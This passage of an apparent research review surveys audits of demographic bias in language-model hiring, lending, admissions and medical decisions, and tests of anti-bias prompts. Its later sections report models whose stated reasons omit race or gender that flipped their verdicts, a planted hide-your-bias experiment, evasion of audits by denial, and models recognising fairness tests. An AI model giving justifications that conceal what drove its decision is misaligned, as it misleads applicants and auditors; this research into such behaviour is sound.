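Scoring people separately does not always solve the problem. The model that Karvonen and Marks tested judged each résumé separately and still favoured Black and female candidates, perhaps because the prompt described a very selective employer, which required finer distinctions than a score out of ten does.

Rozado's results are compatible with GPT-4 sending Julia to the wedding workshop. In the test used by Bai and colleagues, each person gets a role, so the test measures which role a model matches with a woman and can't detect an overall preference for women. A model can favour women for every job and still favour them more for some jobs than others. Rozado found something like this: the models' preference for women was stronger in occupations that employ more women, with a correlation of .48, and carpentry was the only occupation where the preference wasn't statistically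 significant.

A second report, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, by Rozado (2026), compared decisions about good outcomes with decisions about bad ones. When twenty models chose between a man and a woman for things like promotions, mortgages and university places, they picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When they had to choose whom to lay off, evict or arrest, they picked the man only 51.3% of the time. If the models rated women more highly in general, they should have picked the man for bad outcomes more often than that. They may instead have learned that giving women opportunities is good, which wouldn't affect whom they lay off. Race and ethnicity made very little difference in either kind of decision.

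### Audits of race

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 counterfactual pairs of applicants with distinctively Black or white names, for about 6,000 real job postings. The models saw one applicant at a time and answered only "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a decision gap of 2.1 points. That is a little larger than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male applicants. These are some of the results:

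| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points for white names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 points for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, 3.0 points in favour of Black names. The change since 2023 is less certain than the individual gaps because only one model represents that year. Still, none of the later models, which came from eight companies over three years, leaned significantly in the same direction as the 2023 model.

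A stereotype test can reveal little about how a model makes hiring decisions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had the worst overall score on ImplicitBBQ and scored 0.38 on gender, but Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women in hiring and had no clear race gap.

Older work found the opposite leaning. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) covers more than two million emails in which models told applicants the outcome of a hiring decision. The prompts gave the applicant's first name, and the models tended to favour white applicants. Few employers would hire this way, and the models had much less information than a CV provides, so the name could affect the decision more.

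Dialect also produces different results from names. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, describe earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested it. The gap was larger in models trained with human feedback. Haq and Saldías's own experiment found that two small open-weight models refused more requests from users who said they were Black, and almost none from users who wrote in African American Vernacular English. The dialect users also got more negative content on sensitive topics such as politics and religion, though it's debatable whether a franker answer counts as worse treatment.

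In medicine, the newest results show little racial bias of any kind. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) varied patients' race and sex in otherwise identical cases. The larger of its two studies tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings were very close across groups. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of around 20 percentage points. The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race or sex. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

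Young and Matthews also describe a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and asking models to rank people instead of rating them affected results about as much as changing the names did. Because results are this mixed, a claim that "AI discriminates against" some group needs to specify the model and the task.

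### Different cues, different answers

A claim that a model leans against a group also needs to specify the cue that signalled the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled the user's race and gender with a first name, an earlier conversation or a direct statement such as "User is a Black male". For race, they also rewrote questions in African American Vernacular English. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

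Three models each gave three kinds of advice, which made nine combinations to check for bias. In eight of the nine, for race and for gender alike, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. A model might appear to favour Black users in legal advice when tested with one cue and white users when tested with another. Someone who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

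Tests that used names seldom differed from the majority result, and different lists of names gave nearly identical results. It is therefore reasonable to compare the hiring audits by Rozado and by Gao and colleagues, which both used names. Tests that used dialect differed from the majority most often, so dialect studies and name studies can reach different conclusions about the same model and both be right.

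Part of the reason is that models don't always detect the user's race from the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified as Black more than 99% of users whom the prompt described as Black, but only 9% to 36% of users with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. Earlier conversations revealed race less than 2% of the time. A test that finds no bias may therefore have used a cue that the model rarely detected. Asking for a guess is only a rough check, though, because the guess may not match what the model detects while giving advice.

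Cues also carry other information. Another model, OLMo2 7B, never guessed that dialect users were Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. It seems to have reacted to the grammar and vocabulary without inferring race. Across all nine combinations, the prompt's reading level also predicted the answer. A Black user who writes in dialect gets a different answer whether the model infers race or reacts only to the language, but training the model to ignore race might not fix the second problem.

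### Training text and alignment

Training text is an obvious source of bias. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) gives direct evidence from an experiment in which models further trained on tweets by US partisans absorbed the partisans' biases. Young and Matthews point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain patients differently by race and gender before developers had begun aligning models in the modern way, so that difference must have come from the training text.

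The text that developers leave out of training data also matters. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that automated quality filters disproportionately remove African American Language, which makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A model trained on little text in a dialect may handle it badly, even if nothing in the training data was hostile to its speakers.

Training text alone doesn't easily explain why the leaning reversed after GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training overcorrected the old bias, and that developers have since been moving their models closer to neutral. In their audit, the models that favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women, as one would expect if the models had learned a general lesson about disadvantaged groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the term "prosocial overcorrection"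 for this kind of pattern.

ImplicitBBQ contains a clearer example of overcorrection. When the story named the region people came from, several open-weight models picked the counter-stereotypical person even though that contradicted the story. They didn't do this when the story only hinted at the region. Their training seems to have made them react to the label.

But none of this shows that alignment is the cause, because the companies also changed their training text between models. Rozado suggests that text from universities, the media and Wikipedia may itself teach models to favour some groups, and that the people who write example answers may add their own values. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after the later stages of training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) did this for hiring and found that models were 3.6% less likely to hire older workers after those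 stages than before.

The bias against older applicants is hard to describe as overcorrection, since anti-discrimination law protects older workers. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, the bias came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses. That stage also brought the biggest improvement in choosing applicants by their skills and experience. Perhaps the models learned some of recruiters' prejudices along with their hiring criteria. Since the bias was similar across models, an older applicant rejected by one company's software may fare no better with another's.

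Alignment can also bias a model against speakers of a dialect. Developers often use a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers during training. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that reward models often give lower scores to African American Language. So alignment may teach a model both to favour an applicant with a Black name and to prefer standard English.

### Stereotypes learned during a task

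A model can also form a bias that it didn't start with. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a hiring game from a psychology experiment on people. The game uses four made-up ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, so the models can't have read anything about them. Yildirim reported on the research in July 2026 in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*.

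*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes how the game works. A model fills 40 vacancies across 20 kinds of job in an imaginary city. For each vacancy, it chooses from a set of candidates, one from each group, then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model doesn't know this.

Suppose the model hires an Aima teacher who fails. It infers that Aimas may be better at manual work and hires one to collect rubbish, who succeeds. That success reinforces the inference, so when the city needs a doctor, the model chooses a Reku. The inference is wrong, but the model will rarely get evidence against it because it has stopped hiring Aimas for skilled jobs.

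The model has very little evidence for such theories. There are 80 combinations of group and job, so 40 hires can cover at most half of them, and on average only four of those hires will fail. Being wrong also doesn't hurt the model's results. Everyone is equally likely to succeed, so hiring by stereotype works as well as hiring at random.

Models separated the groups into different kinds of job more strongly than people did, averaging 1.39 on a measure of this separation, compared with 0.84 for people. *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* (Flanagan, 2026) reports 1.83 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, close to the maximum. Wu and colleagues report that the problem was worse in newer and larger models, and link it to the trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (sticking with what has worked so far). A model that generalises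 quickly will stop exploring sooner.

The disadvantaged group varied from run to run, depending on who happened to fail early, so an audit that averaged over many runs could find no bias. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports this pattern in groups of interacting AI agents, which formed stereotypes within individual runs but had no consistent bias across them. Software that scores each CV in a fresh session can't develop a bias this way. An agent that hires people for months and keeps notes on their performance could, even though the failures in its notes would be real.

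## Does telling a model to be fair work?

Employers can add an anti-bias instruction to the prompt, which is easy and needs no access to the model's internals. In a large 2023 test that used short scenarios, this nearly eliminated the gaps between demographic groups. Later tests with résumés and more realistic prompts found gaps of several points despite the instruction, mostly in favour of Black and female applicants.

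### Early success with short scenarios

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested only Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They used 70 paragraph-long scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts.

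Without an instruction, Claude 2.0 leaned towards women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and against older people. The researchers measured this with a discrimination score:

score = log-odds of "yes" for the group − log-odds of "yes" for a 60-year-old white man

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the white man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance. This scale shows differences that are easy to miss in percentages when a model nearly always says yes. A rise from 95% to 98% is 3 percentage points, but it gives a score of almost 1.

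The researchers then told Claude 2.0 that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics and that it should decide as if it had seen a redacted profile. In another version, they warned it of legal trouble if it discriminated for or against disadvantaged groups. Either instruction reduced the average score to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about .92 with the old ones, so Claude 2.0 hadn't narrowed the gap by giving everybody the same answer.

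Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer inputs such as résumés might change these conclusions. Another reason for caution is that the score varied about as much with the scenario's writing style as with the choice of instruction.

### Adding a real employer

Karvonen and Marks tested longer inputs in 2025. They took 120 real résumés from IT workers, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each résumé names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

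- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues, slightly adapted, which also forbids favouring disadvantaged groups
- advice to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a long statement on fairness, which says that favouring either race replaces one bias with another

With a simple prompt, the average race gap was below 2 points for all seven models. GPT-4o did favour women by almost 4 points. The researchers then named Meta as the employer, gave the job locations and pasted in text about company culture from Meta's careers website. The table shows how far each model favoured Black applicants, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions:

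| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Gender gaps also grew for most models, reaching about 7 points in favour of women for Mistral Small. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The gap reached about 15 points for some combinations of model, prompt and instruction.

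These results show that a gap can persist despite an anti-bias instruction. Every prompt contained such an instruction, so the size of the gap without one is unknown. The instructions may have helped somewhat.

The simple prompts may also have hidden some bias. Models accepted 68% to 96% of applicants on those prompts, which left fewer borderline cases where bias could change the decision. With Meta's details, they accepted 30% to 86%. But high acceptance rates can't fully explain the smaller race gaps on simple prompts. GPT-4o accepted about 72% of applicants on a simple prompt with the long fairness statement and had almost no race gap. With Meta's details and the advice on hidden assumptions, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a larger share of applicants, but its rate was 86% for Black applicants and 78% for white applicants.

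### Asking for reasons

The models in that table answered only "yes" or "no". Karvonen and Marks also asked three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. In a further test they added the selectivity rule, which said that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that only about the top 10% of IT professionals should get through. These are the average race gaps in favour of Black applicants, rounded to whole points, all with Meta's details:

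| Model | Yes or no only | With reasoning | With reasoning and the "top 10%" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude (4 Sonnet, then 3.5 Sonnet) | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The paper describes the gap as disappearing with reasoning and returning with the rule. That fits Gemini well but GPT-4o poorly, since much of GPT-4o's gap remained with reasoning and the rule hardly changed it. The Claude results are harder to interpret because the researchers switched to an older model. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the rule.

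Changes in Gemini's strictness may explain much of this pattern. Gemini accepted between 37% and 66% of applicants when it gave only a verdict, at least 80% when it also gave reasons, and between 37% and 57% once the rule applied. Its race gap was large whenever it rejected many applicants. If strictness is the explanation, giving reasons made Gemini more lenient but not necessarily fairer.

When a model rejects nearly everyone, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Given both the rule and the advice on hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 6% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants. The gap was only about 6 points, but Black applicants were about twice as likely to get an interview.

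To get enough acceptances from Claude 4 Sonnet, Karvonen and Marks relaxed the rule to 20 interviews, the setting that produced the write-ups on Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. For 63 résumés, the model's decision changed when the name changed. They searched the model's stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which the model acknowledged race or gender as a factor. They found none in the other commercial models' reasoning either.

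Reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on bias in other tests. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which covers 18 models and résumés adapted to Singapore, reports that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models. The résumés had no names, but languages and hobbies hinted at ethnicity and gender. Chinese and Caucasian men did better than Malay and Indian women, so the direction of the bias also differed from that in the American résumés.

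### Other instructions, other models

An instruction can affect two decisions about the same person differently. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked older models (Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to rate applicants, decide whether to hire them and set their pay. Women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most of the models offered women less money.

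The researchers tried adding a line about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, and they also tried asking the models for reasons. Neither reliably reduced the bias, and with one of these prompts a Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, whereas in the tests by Karvonen and Marks it had made Gemini more likely to hire.

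The fairness prompts worked best on pay, the one decision that favoured men. Perhaps they pushed the models towards women rather than towards equal treatment, which would reduce bias in pay but increase it in hiring. This is hard to confirm because Gerszberg and colleagues scored bias using p-values, which reflect how strong the evidence for a gap is rather than how big the gap is.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction to disregard name and gender completely and not even infer gender from the name. It used five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in 2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, under 12 male and 12 female names.

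Without the instruction to be fair, women scored 0.16 points higher on average. With it, they scored 0.14 points higher, and the change was not statistically significant. The confidence interval suggests that the instruction removed at most about 0.07 points, less than half the gap. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap, as expected, since the name was the only difference between the two prompts.

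Some newer models may have little bias for an instruction to remove. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, using short prompts with no anti-bias instruction. The models' shortlisting rates for Black and white applicants differed by only 0.2 points. The earlier audit by Gao and colleagues also gave no fairness instruction, and most models released since 2024 had race gaps of about 1 point or less.

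However, the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt included a real employer. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts had no culture pages or selectivity rule, so their result doesn't show how these newer models would behave in a fuller hiring prompt. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. When the researchers placed near-identical candidates side by side and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave that answer only 2% of the time for better-disguised comparisons, which also showed no significant race gap, so recognition can't easily explain the result.

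Some employers may tell the model it is a fair recruiter instead of giving it a rule. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and older DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models. They had each model estimate salaries both as a busy recruiter with no training on bias and as a senior expert with fairness training and a structured method. In both roles, every model's estimates were about 1% to 3% higher for men. The expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

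Part of that salary gap came from the résumés, which described men and women in different terms, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". When the wording was the same, the researchers detected an effect of male names and pronouns in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. The expert role may have weakened this effect in some models, but it's unclear whether the expert's fairness training, seniority or structured method was responsible.

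### Why the instruction may fail

To ignore someone's race, a model has to give the answer it would have given without knowing it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They adapted 65 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They also ran each scenario without race or gender, so they knew each model's real "blind" answer. The table gives the average distance from that answer, in log-odds:

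| What the researchers added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy, with a request to forget the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The three instructions partly reduced the gaps between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. All three instructions also moved the answers further from the blind ones. This can happen if an instruction narrows the gaps but also makes the model more likely to say yes to everyone. Tamkin and colleagues checked for distortion using a correlation, which would not detect such a shift because adding the same amount to every answer leaves a correlation unchanged.

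These distances may exaggerate the practical effect. A model whose probability of "yes" rises from 99% to 99.99% has moved by more than 4 on this scale without changing its decision. Some of the movement may also come from the extra text, since any change in wording can shift a model's answers. Still, the most direct request, for the model to answer as if it didn't know, produced the worst match. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias showing that people are also bad at estimating what they would have thought before learning a fact, even when researchers tell them to try.

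A simpler possibility is that the instruction changes what the model writes but not how it weighs the facts. A model can leave race out of its reasoning and still treat military experience as a strength for one applicant and a weakness for another. None of the four instructions specifies how much that experience should count. The 63 reversed verdicts fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the model might have left race out without any instruction. A better test would be to run the same prompts with and without an instruction, then compare the gaps and the reasoning.

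In an exploratory analysis of the models' internal processing, Karvonen and Marks found signs that features related to race and gender were active in later stages even though the written reasoning didn't mention them. They drew no strong conclusions because they tested few models and had many choices about how to run the analysis.

Other parts of the prompt may also weaken the instruction's effect. Gaps grew when the researchers added company details and kept the instructions the same, as this explanation predicts. The gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted the part of Meta's page about diversity, which they had suspected was responsible. The deletion left phrases such as "Serve everyone", but those few words seem unlikely to account for the whole effect. Length alone doesn't explain the gaps well either, because the short selectivity rule also brought gaps back. To isolate the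 effect of length, researchers could replace the company details with irrelevant text of the same length.

Finally, mentioning discrimination may cause overcorrection. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 in log-odds in a scholarship scenario, but favoured women by 1.95 when they asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women at first, then favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. A general tendency to favour disadvantaged groups wouldn't explain Qwen's shift towards men.

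The broader evidence suggests the instruction is not the main source of the leaning. Gao and colleagues found that models favoured Black and female applicants without such an instruction. If the instruction caused overcorrection, it should have increased women's advantage in the Japanese test, but on average that advantage shrank slightly. Training could still have caused the leaning, but it could not have caused the stereotypes that models formed about made-up groups in the study by Wu and colleagues.

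### Would better wording help?

Researchers have tried only a small number of instructions, so a better one may exist. Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single wording. Karvonen and Marks give separate results for their four instructions, which differ a lot in length and approach. The table averages their results across the seven models that received Meta's details and gave only a verdict:

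| Instruction | Gap in favour of Black applicants | Gap in favour of women |
|---|---|---|
| Short legal reminder | 7.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Legal warning against bias in either direction | 6.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Advice to check hidden assumptions | 7.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Long statement on fairness | 8.4 points | 2.5 points |

With the long statement, the gender gap was the smallest and the race gap the largest, despite the statement's explicit warning against favouring either race. The differences between instructions are small enough that some may be due to chance. There is little sign that a longer or more explicit instruction solves the problem.

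The legal warning is the most direct test because it had already worked on Claude 2.0. With Meta's details, a nearly identical warning still left race gaps of 7 points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best wording also depended on the model. With the short legal reminder, GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by only 1 point, but Claude 4 Sonnet favoured them by 11. GPT-4o still favoured women by 8 points with that reminder.

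Research on other tasks has found similar results. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested several debiasing prompts on Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models. The models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to and answer questions about people. The prompts had different strengths, but none reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups. The models are older and the tasks are very different from hiring, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an employer's prompt would perform.

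Some wording may still work for a particular model and job, but it is hard to know in advance which. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict from the models' internals which instructions would fail, and got inconsistent results. An employer would therefore need to test an instruction on the full prompt, and again after changing the model or the job description.

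## Do a model's stated reasons reveal the influence of the group?

An employer who can't rely on an anti-bias instruction often can't detect the bias from the model's stated reasons either, because models tend to leave out race, gender and religion even when they cite most of the other things that affect their decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that none of the reasons given for 63 reversed résumé decisions acknowledged race or gender, but they were checking for influences they already suspected. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search so that it could also find influences nobody had thought to test.

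### How the search works

Seven models made three kinds of decision and explained each one step by step. They screened 1,336 résumés for a technical job at Meta, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each kind of decision, the search has five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model reads 30 varied files and suggests *concepts*, meaning features that might sway a biased person, such as gender, seniority or writing style. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
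2. A second model writes two versions of each file, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or reverses it. A third model checks a sample of these pairs for unrelated changes, and the search discards the concept if more than a quarter of them fail.
3. The tested model judges the original files. If it cites the concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops the concept, since the model is already open about it.
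4. The tested model judges both versions of each file. Where the verdict flips, another model checks whether either answer cites the concept. The search drops the concept if this happens in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.
5. McNemar's test shows whether the flips lean one way by more than chance would explain.

The last step is necessary because some verdicts would have flipped even if the two files had been identical. If *b* pairs flip in one direction and *c* in the other, the test uses this statistic:

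statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose again that 60 pairs flip. The table shows how the result depends on the split:

| Split | Statistic | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 29 | 0.07 | 80% |
| 40 to 20 | 6.7 | 1% |
| 45 to 15 | 15 | 0.01% |

A 40–20 split would pass the usual 5% threshold in a study of one concept. But testing 90 harmless concepts at that level would flag four or five by chance. The researchers therefore divide 5% by the number of concepts, which gives about 0.06% for 90 concepts. Only the 45–15 split passes this stricter threshold.

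The 30% threshold for citing a concept is arbitrary, but its exact value matters little because models usually cited a concept either rarely or routinely. Only about 8% of the concepts checked in flipped pairs had rates between 20% and 40%. The model that checked for citations agreed with two human annotators' consensus on only 84 of 100 samples. It more often reported a mention that wasn't there than missed a real one, which would make the search overlook some real biases.

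Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search on biases they had planted. They told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and hide it, and the search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because the checker misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. When they told the model to be open about its preference, the search correctly dropped the concept in all 40 cases. The test shows that the method can find a hidden preference of a known kind, although following an explicit instruction is different from having a bias acquired in training.

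### Same finances, opposite verdicts

Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite verdicts on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) as decisive in one answer and as outweighed in the other. It did not cite religion in either answer.

Each answer looks sound on its own, because lenders worry about debt and also make allowances for borrowers who seem reliable. The problem is visible only when the two answers are compared. Across all pairs that tested this concept, Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the verdict flipped.

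Another pair of applications shows selective emphasis more clearly. Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 and a poor credit score of 567, asks to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called his income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The suspicion is reasonable, since few janitors earn that much, but Claude raised it only when the applicant was described as Caucasian.

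Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a university applicant who had perfect grades, a modest SAT score of 1130 and a lawn care business. It rejected the applicant when he was named Christopher, describing the score as a "significant hurdle". It admitted the applicant when she was named Christina, writing that the score might not fully reflect her academic potential and that her entrepreneurial spirit was "truly impressive".

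The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, and any one of them could be a chance reversal. The published figures for the ethnicity test show roughly how common those are. Claude favoured the minority version by 6 points over 1,490 pairs, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion. By McNemar's formula, those figures imply that about 150 pairs flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. If the 30 were chance reversals, about 30 of the 120 probably were too. Race made no difference in those cases, so an explanation that didn't mention it left nothing out, but nobody could pick them out by reading the explanations.

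### Results for seven models

The table shows the largest unverbalised gap, in percentage points, that Arcuschin and colleagues found for gender and for race or ethnicity. All these gaps favoured women or minority applicants.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Race 3.3 | Gender 2.1 | Race 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gender 5.0 | None | Race 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gender 2.9 | Gender 2.8 | Gender 4.3 |
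| GPT-4.1 | Gender 3.0, race 3.4 | Gender 1.7 | Gender 2.7, race 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Race 3.1 | Gender 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Gender 3.7, race 5.1 | Gender 2.2, race 2.2 | Gender 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gender 5.1, race 3.7 | Race 6.0 | Race 4.6 |

The search flagged 52 biases, but many of them overlap. For example, four of Claude's hiring results test for gender in different ways. The sizes of the biases are also approximate. When the researchers generated three fresh sets of résumé pairs for one gender concept, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The direction of the bias stayed the same across repeats for all nine concepts they tried.

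The published confidence intervals are too wide because the researchers calculated them with a method for independent groups, which ignores the fact that each file appears in both versions. So although a third of the intervals include zero, this doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that the biases are significant. McNemar's test is a better guide to whether the bias exists.

A missing entry in the table doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. Gemma 3 27B has no entry for gender in loan decisions because it cited gender too often for gender to count as an unstated factor. Of the concepts that the search left out for the six models other than Grok, 83% were excluded because the model cited them and 17% because their effect wasn't significant.

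A model that cites a factor in one kind of decision may not cite it in another, even when the factor affects both. Three models favoured loan applicants who wrote flawless English by 2 to 5 points and almost never gave this as a reason. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning.

Extra training in reasoning didn't reduce the number of unverbalised biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which has such training, with an ordinary model built on the same base. In the loan test, QwQ cited 96 of the 99 concepts that significantly affected its decisions, and the ordinary model cited 104 of 107. That left three unverbalised biases in each model, mostly involving race and gender. The researchers contrast this with work by Chua and Evans, who planted artificial hints in questions. Reasoning models reported using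 the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A hint such as a professor's suggested answer is probably easier for a model to identify as a reason than a slight preference for some names.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used real mortgage applications and found bias in the opposite direction. Several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the disparities were larger for riskier loans. The two studies used different applications and signalled race differently, so it is unclear why their results differ.

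### Grok mentions race more often

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open about demographics than the other models. Race came up as a consideration in 67.5% of its answers to unmodified university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude. It guessed from the name Shanice that one applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and wrote that this "adds diversity value". The prompt had not asked it to consider diversity.

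Of 30 concepts the search flagged in other models, it flagged only three in Grok. It dropped ten of the rest because Grok mentioned them, and 17 because their effect was not significant. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that Grok has the same underlying biases as GPT-4.1 but mentions them. That is plausible for admissions, since Grok treated minority background as a point in the applicant's favour. But the search drops frequently cited concepts before measuring their effect, so it did not measure how much race changed Grok's admissions decisions.

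In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search can't show whether they influenced the verdict anyway, because it counts even a dismissal as a mention. A model could therefore escape detection by denying the influence of race in every answer. To test a denial, an auditor has to change the applicant's race and see whether the verdict changes.

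### What a missing mention can mean

The omission of a concept from a model's stated reasons matters only if that concept caused the decision to flip, and it is difficult to change one feature of a file without changing others. The quality check discarded 42% of all concepts for this reason, including nearly two-thirds of those for hiring. For example, résumés rewritten to test age also gained or lost years of experience, and résumés shortened to test length lost real achievements.

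Some of the remaining pairs differ in more than the trait they are meant to test. In the pair that Arcuschin and colleagues use to illustrate a bias towards formal writing, the casual applicant wants a holiday to relax and have a good time, while the formal applicant wants one so that the whole family can recharge. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but it may have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone. The gender and race pairs are better controlled, since most of them change only names and pronouns, although some signal race by adding membership of a historically Black fraternity.

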